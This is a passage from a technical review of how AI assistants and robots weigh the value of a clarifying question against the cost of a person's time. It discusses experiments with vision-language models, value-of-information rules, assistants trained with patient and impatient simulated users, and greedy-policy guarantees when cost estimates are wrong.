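For a single question, a larger error in the price is no worse than a smaller one that leads to the same decision. The loss depends on the squared error only when averaged over questions of different value. If the robot's confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, mistaking a price of 3 for 6, or 6 for 3, would change the decision for 35% of failures and lose an average of 3² / (2 × 8.5) = 0.53 retries per failure.

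Pathak and Krishna then gave this choice to six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. The models saw camera frames of the failure, and in the main version the prompt stated the costs. Most measures of the models' confidence had no useful relation to whether they were right, so the researchers computed the best policy from each model's measured accuracy. Accuracy for dropped objects was about 0.32, which makes a question worth about 5.3. The best policy was therefore to ask every time when a question cost 1 or 3, and never when it cost 6 or 10.

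When a single accuracy figure is used for every failure, all the questions have the same value and the smooth formula no longer applies. If the true cost is 3, any price below 5.3 does no harm, and any price above 5.3 loses 2.3 on every failure.

The models' behaviour hardly depended on the cost. The table shows how often they asked about dropped objects, and their average loss compared with the best policy, in retries:

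| Model | Asked at cost 3 | Asked at cost 10 | Loss at cost 3 | Loss at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 100% | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Pixtral | 100% | 100% | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 100% | 100% | −0.1 | 5.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 86% | 86% | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| InternVL3 | 86% | 77% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 23% | 29% | 1.9 | 1.2 |

InternVL3 asked a little less as the cost rose, but the drop was much too small. Llama asked slightly more. Cosmos-Reason2's ask rate ranged from 11% to 89% depending on the wording of the prompt, but it did not respond to the cost stated there. Each figure comes from 35 failures, so differences of a retry or two between models may be chance, but the lack of response to the cost is clear.

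These models didn't use the cost estimate they had, so a better one would not have helped them. Pathak and Krishna recommend making the decision outside the model, using its measured accuracy and the stated costs. They didn't test frontier models, which may follow a stated cost more closely.

### When the system knows the new price

Many experiments vary the price and give the system each new value. They measure how well the system adapts to a known price, not the effect of using a wrong one. The comparison of REVOIR with other methods across exchange rates is an example, because it used each method's best configuration at each rate.

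Dong and colleagues also gave their value-of-information rule the price. The table shows its scores in the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The alternatives were asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model was confident enough, letting the model decide, and never asking.

| Price per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
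| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

The comparison gives the alternatives an advantage, because Dong and colleagues retuned them at each price, while the value-of-information rule had no settings to tune.

The score below zero, which tuning doesn't explain, probably arose because the model overestimated what answers were worth. Overestimating has the same effect as charging too little. If a system values every answer at k times its real value v, it asks when k × v is above the price p, or when v is above p / k. A system that overestimates values by 50% and charges the correct price of 0.20 therefore behaves as if the price were 0.13.

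This would also explain why the rule did well at low prices. At a price of 0.01, overestimating values by half lowers the effective price by only 0.003, but at 0.20 it lowers it by 0.067. Dong and colleagues didn't measure the error in the values, but they found that the model's probabilities were less accurate for medical diagnoses than for animals. A correct diagnosis also earned ten times as much, so errors in those probabilities had a large effect on the estimated value of a question.

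The robots' questions could be overvalued too. In the main test, the simulated person named the cause using the same words as the robot's list of options. When the person instead described what they had seen, such as the object sliding out of the fingers, Qwen's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%. Without asking, Qwen averaged about 24% across dropped and missing objects. A wrong repair costs 10 more than a right one, so the value of a question fell from about 5.5 to 3.0. A question that costs 3 would therefore only break even, although the main test made it look well worth asking.

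Dong and colleagues' figures also show the effect of not updating a price. At a price of 0.05, the best alternative was to ask five questions every time, which scored 3.65. The same policy scored 0.90 at 0.10 and −4.60 at 0.20. A designer who tuned the system for the first price and never updated it would lose far more than the value-of-information rule did, despite that rule's errors.

### When training assumed a different user

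A trained system can learn assumptions about how much effort its questions take to answer, and the designer can't correct these by simply changing a number. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an assistant that asks about a picture before writing a description for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details, and rewarded the assistant for the share it recovered.

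Both versions started from Qwen3-8B and asked one question per missing detail during training. One trained with patient simulated users, who answered every question, and the other with impatient users, who stopped answering at an unpredictable point, after about two thirds of the questions on average. The researchers tested both versions with both kinds of user. With open asking, the assistant decided when to stop and could ask up to twice as many questions as there were missing details.

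| Details recovered | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|
| Patient users, one question per detail | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Impatient users, one question per detail | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Impatient users, open asking | 61.9% | 57.7% |

Training with the same kind of user as in testing gave no clear advantage. The version trained with patient users did slightly better with impatient users than the version trained with impatient ones, though differences of 3 or 4 points on 78 test images may be chance. The untrained model recovered only 27.7% with patient users and one question per detail, so learning what to ask mattered far more than which kind of user the model trained with.

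However, the experiment is weak evidence about wrong prices, because it treated patience as a limit on the number of answers, and neither version lost reward for asking a question. An assistant that may be cut off at any moment should ask its most useful questions first, which is also a good habit with a patient user. Neither version practised deciding when to stop asking, which is the decision a price would affect.

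One result suggests that the training carried over to when the assistant stops asking. With patient users and open asking, the version trained with impatient users got 4.8 fewer answers than when it had to ask about every detail, while the other version got 1.9 fewer. It also improved on the untrained model by 51 percentage points, compared with 58 for the other version. The price seems to have been too high, since the users would have answered more questions. But this version also did worse than the other with impatient users, so it may just be a slightly worse assistant.

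Pranav M R and colleagues also tested the patient-trained version and the untrained model with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a picture and could stop answering whenever they liked. The trained assistant produced closer matches. The effort it took depends on the unit:

| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 | −43% |
| Seconds | 534 | 440 | −18% |
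| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 | +37% |

The trained assistant would appear to save a lot of effort under a price per question and less under a price per second, but to require more effort under a price per word. The ranking of methods for choosing sentences to tag also changed with the unit used to measure effort. Even an accurate price per question can therefore give a wrong estimate of the burden if training changes how long the system's questions are.

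The simulated users' patience didn't depend on what the assistant asked. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that real people stop when they feel they have said enough, so better questions may shorten the conversation. If so, a system that treats short conversations as a sign of impatience would overestimate the effort its good questions require.

### When the price is removed

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* comes closest to a direct test of a wrong price. Wang and colleagues let their assistant choose questions as if asking cost nothing, then scored the results at the original cost. They used 180 simulated users with ten tasks each. The score subtracts fixed asking costs and a charge for revealing sensitive information.

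| Policy | Questions per user | Task reward | Reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Normal price | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Price removed | 6.7 | 7.18 | 6.50 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |

Without the price, the assistant asked 1.79 times as many questions. Task reward rose by 0.070, so a designer who looked only at that measure would see a small improvement. But reward after costs fell by 0.257, more than half of what the assistant had gained by asking at all. Each extra question added about 0.02 to task reward and about 0.11 to costs.

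The damage could have been worse, but the assistant still had a cap on the total cost of the questions it could ask before each task, and it still skipped questions it expected to be useless. The policy that asked everything had neither restriction and did much worse than never asking. A cap is crude, but it limits the loss when the price is far too low.

Wang and colleagues also doubled the price in a variant of the assistant that counts a question's benefit to the current task as well as to later ones. They scored it at the original costs over sequences of 1 to 20 tasks, for two groups of users. Doubling the price changed the reward by between −0.12 and +0.12, and seven of the ten changes were negative. They ran no significance tests, so the sign of any one change means little.

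A price that is too high can help if the system overestimates the value of its questions, since the two errors partly cancel. This assistant probably did overestimate it. At the normal price it asked 3.7 questions, while a planner that knew the answers and the future tasks asked only 2.1, and 39% of the assistant's questions turned out to have no benefit. But raising the price is a crude correction because it also discourages useful questions. If someone later fixed the value estimates and left the price too high, the system would ask too few questions.

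The paper has a larger sweep over 96 combinations of weights and caps, but it scores each combination using that combination's own weights. Like Dong and colleagues' comparison, the sweep therefore shows how the assistant behaves when the price is correct.

### Time estimates and the order of queries

A system that ranks queries by benefit per second is less sensitive to some errors in its time estimates. If it overestimates all the times by the same factor, every rate falls by that factor and the order stays the same. The three queries from the comparison of the four rules took 4, 20 and 12 seconds, with rates of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.33. Doubling the times lowers the rates to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.17, and the 4-second query still ranks first.

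If a person is uniformly slow, that therefore doesn't change how the system should rank queries to them. In the eye-tracking experiment, the slowest student took five times as long per phrase as the fastest, but the same order would suit both if every phrase took the slowest student five times as long. Speed does affect when the system should stop asking. If it asks only when a query yields at least 0.2 per second, it would ask all three queries with the original times and only one with the doubled times.

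Errors that differ between queries can change the order. If the first query really takes 8 seconds, its rate is 0.25 and it should come last. Two queries swap places when one time is wrong, relative to the other, by a factor larger than the ratio of their rates. The 12-second and 20-second queries have rates only 11% apart, so a small relative error can swap them, but choosing the wrong one then loses little.

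If each time estimate can be off by a factor of k in either direction, one may be k times too high and another k times too low. The system can then be sure which of two queries has the higher rate only when the rates differ by more than a factor of k². Errors that depend on the kind of query are the most dangerous because they affect every choice in the same way. For instance, if a predictor underestimates how long difficult examples take, the ratio rule will keep choosing them.

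*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a limit on the damage for greedy policies, which choose the query with the best ratio of benefit to cost at each step. If more answers never reduce the total benefit, and a query's expected benefit never rises as other answers come in, a greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected benefit of the best possible policy with the same budget.

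The guarantee also covers policies that are only approximately greedy. If every query the system chooses has at least 1/α of the best available ratio, the guaranteed share is

1 − e^(−1/α)

This definition covers errors in cost. If the system knows every cost to within a factor of k, its choice may look up to k times better than it is, and the best alternative up to k times worse, so α is at most k². Any factor common to all the errors cancels out.

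| Costs known to within a factor of | α | Guaranteed share of the best benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 1 | 63% |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 56% |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 47% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 2 | 4 | 22% |

To restore the 63%, the system needs α times the budget. When costs are known only to within a factor of two, that is four times as much of the person's time. Actual losses are likely to be much smaller, because these worst cases require the errors to work against the best query at every step. Errors in the estimated benefit have the same effect, so if both estimates are wrong, the two values of α multiply.

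The conditions are a more serious restriction than the numbers. Golovin and Krause prove that they hold for active learning when each answer rules out some of the remaining hypotheses and benefit is the total probability ruled out. They can fail when benefit is measured by how much the decision improves. In the example where the season and the purpose of a trip together determined the hotel, neither answer was useful alone, so the second became valuable only after the first. Wang and colleagues also choose questions by net value per unit of cost, but they claim no guarantee because they haven't established that their measure of benefit meets the conditions.

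The guarantee also takes the budget as given. It compares the system with the best policy that uses the same amount of the person's time, so it holds even if the person would rather have spent that time on something else.
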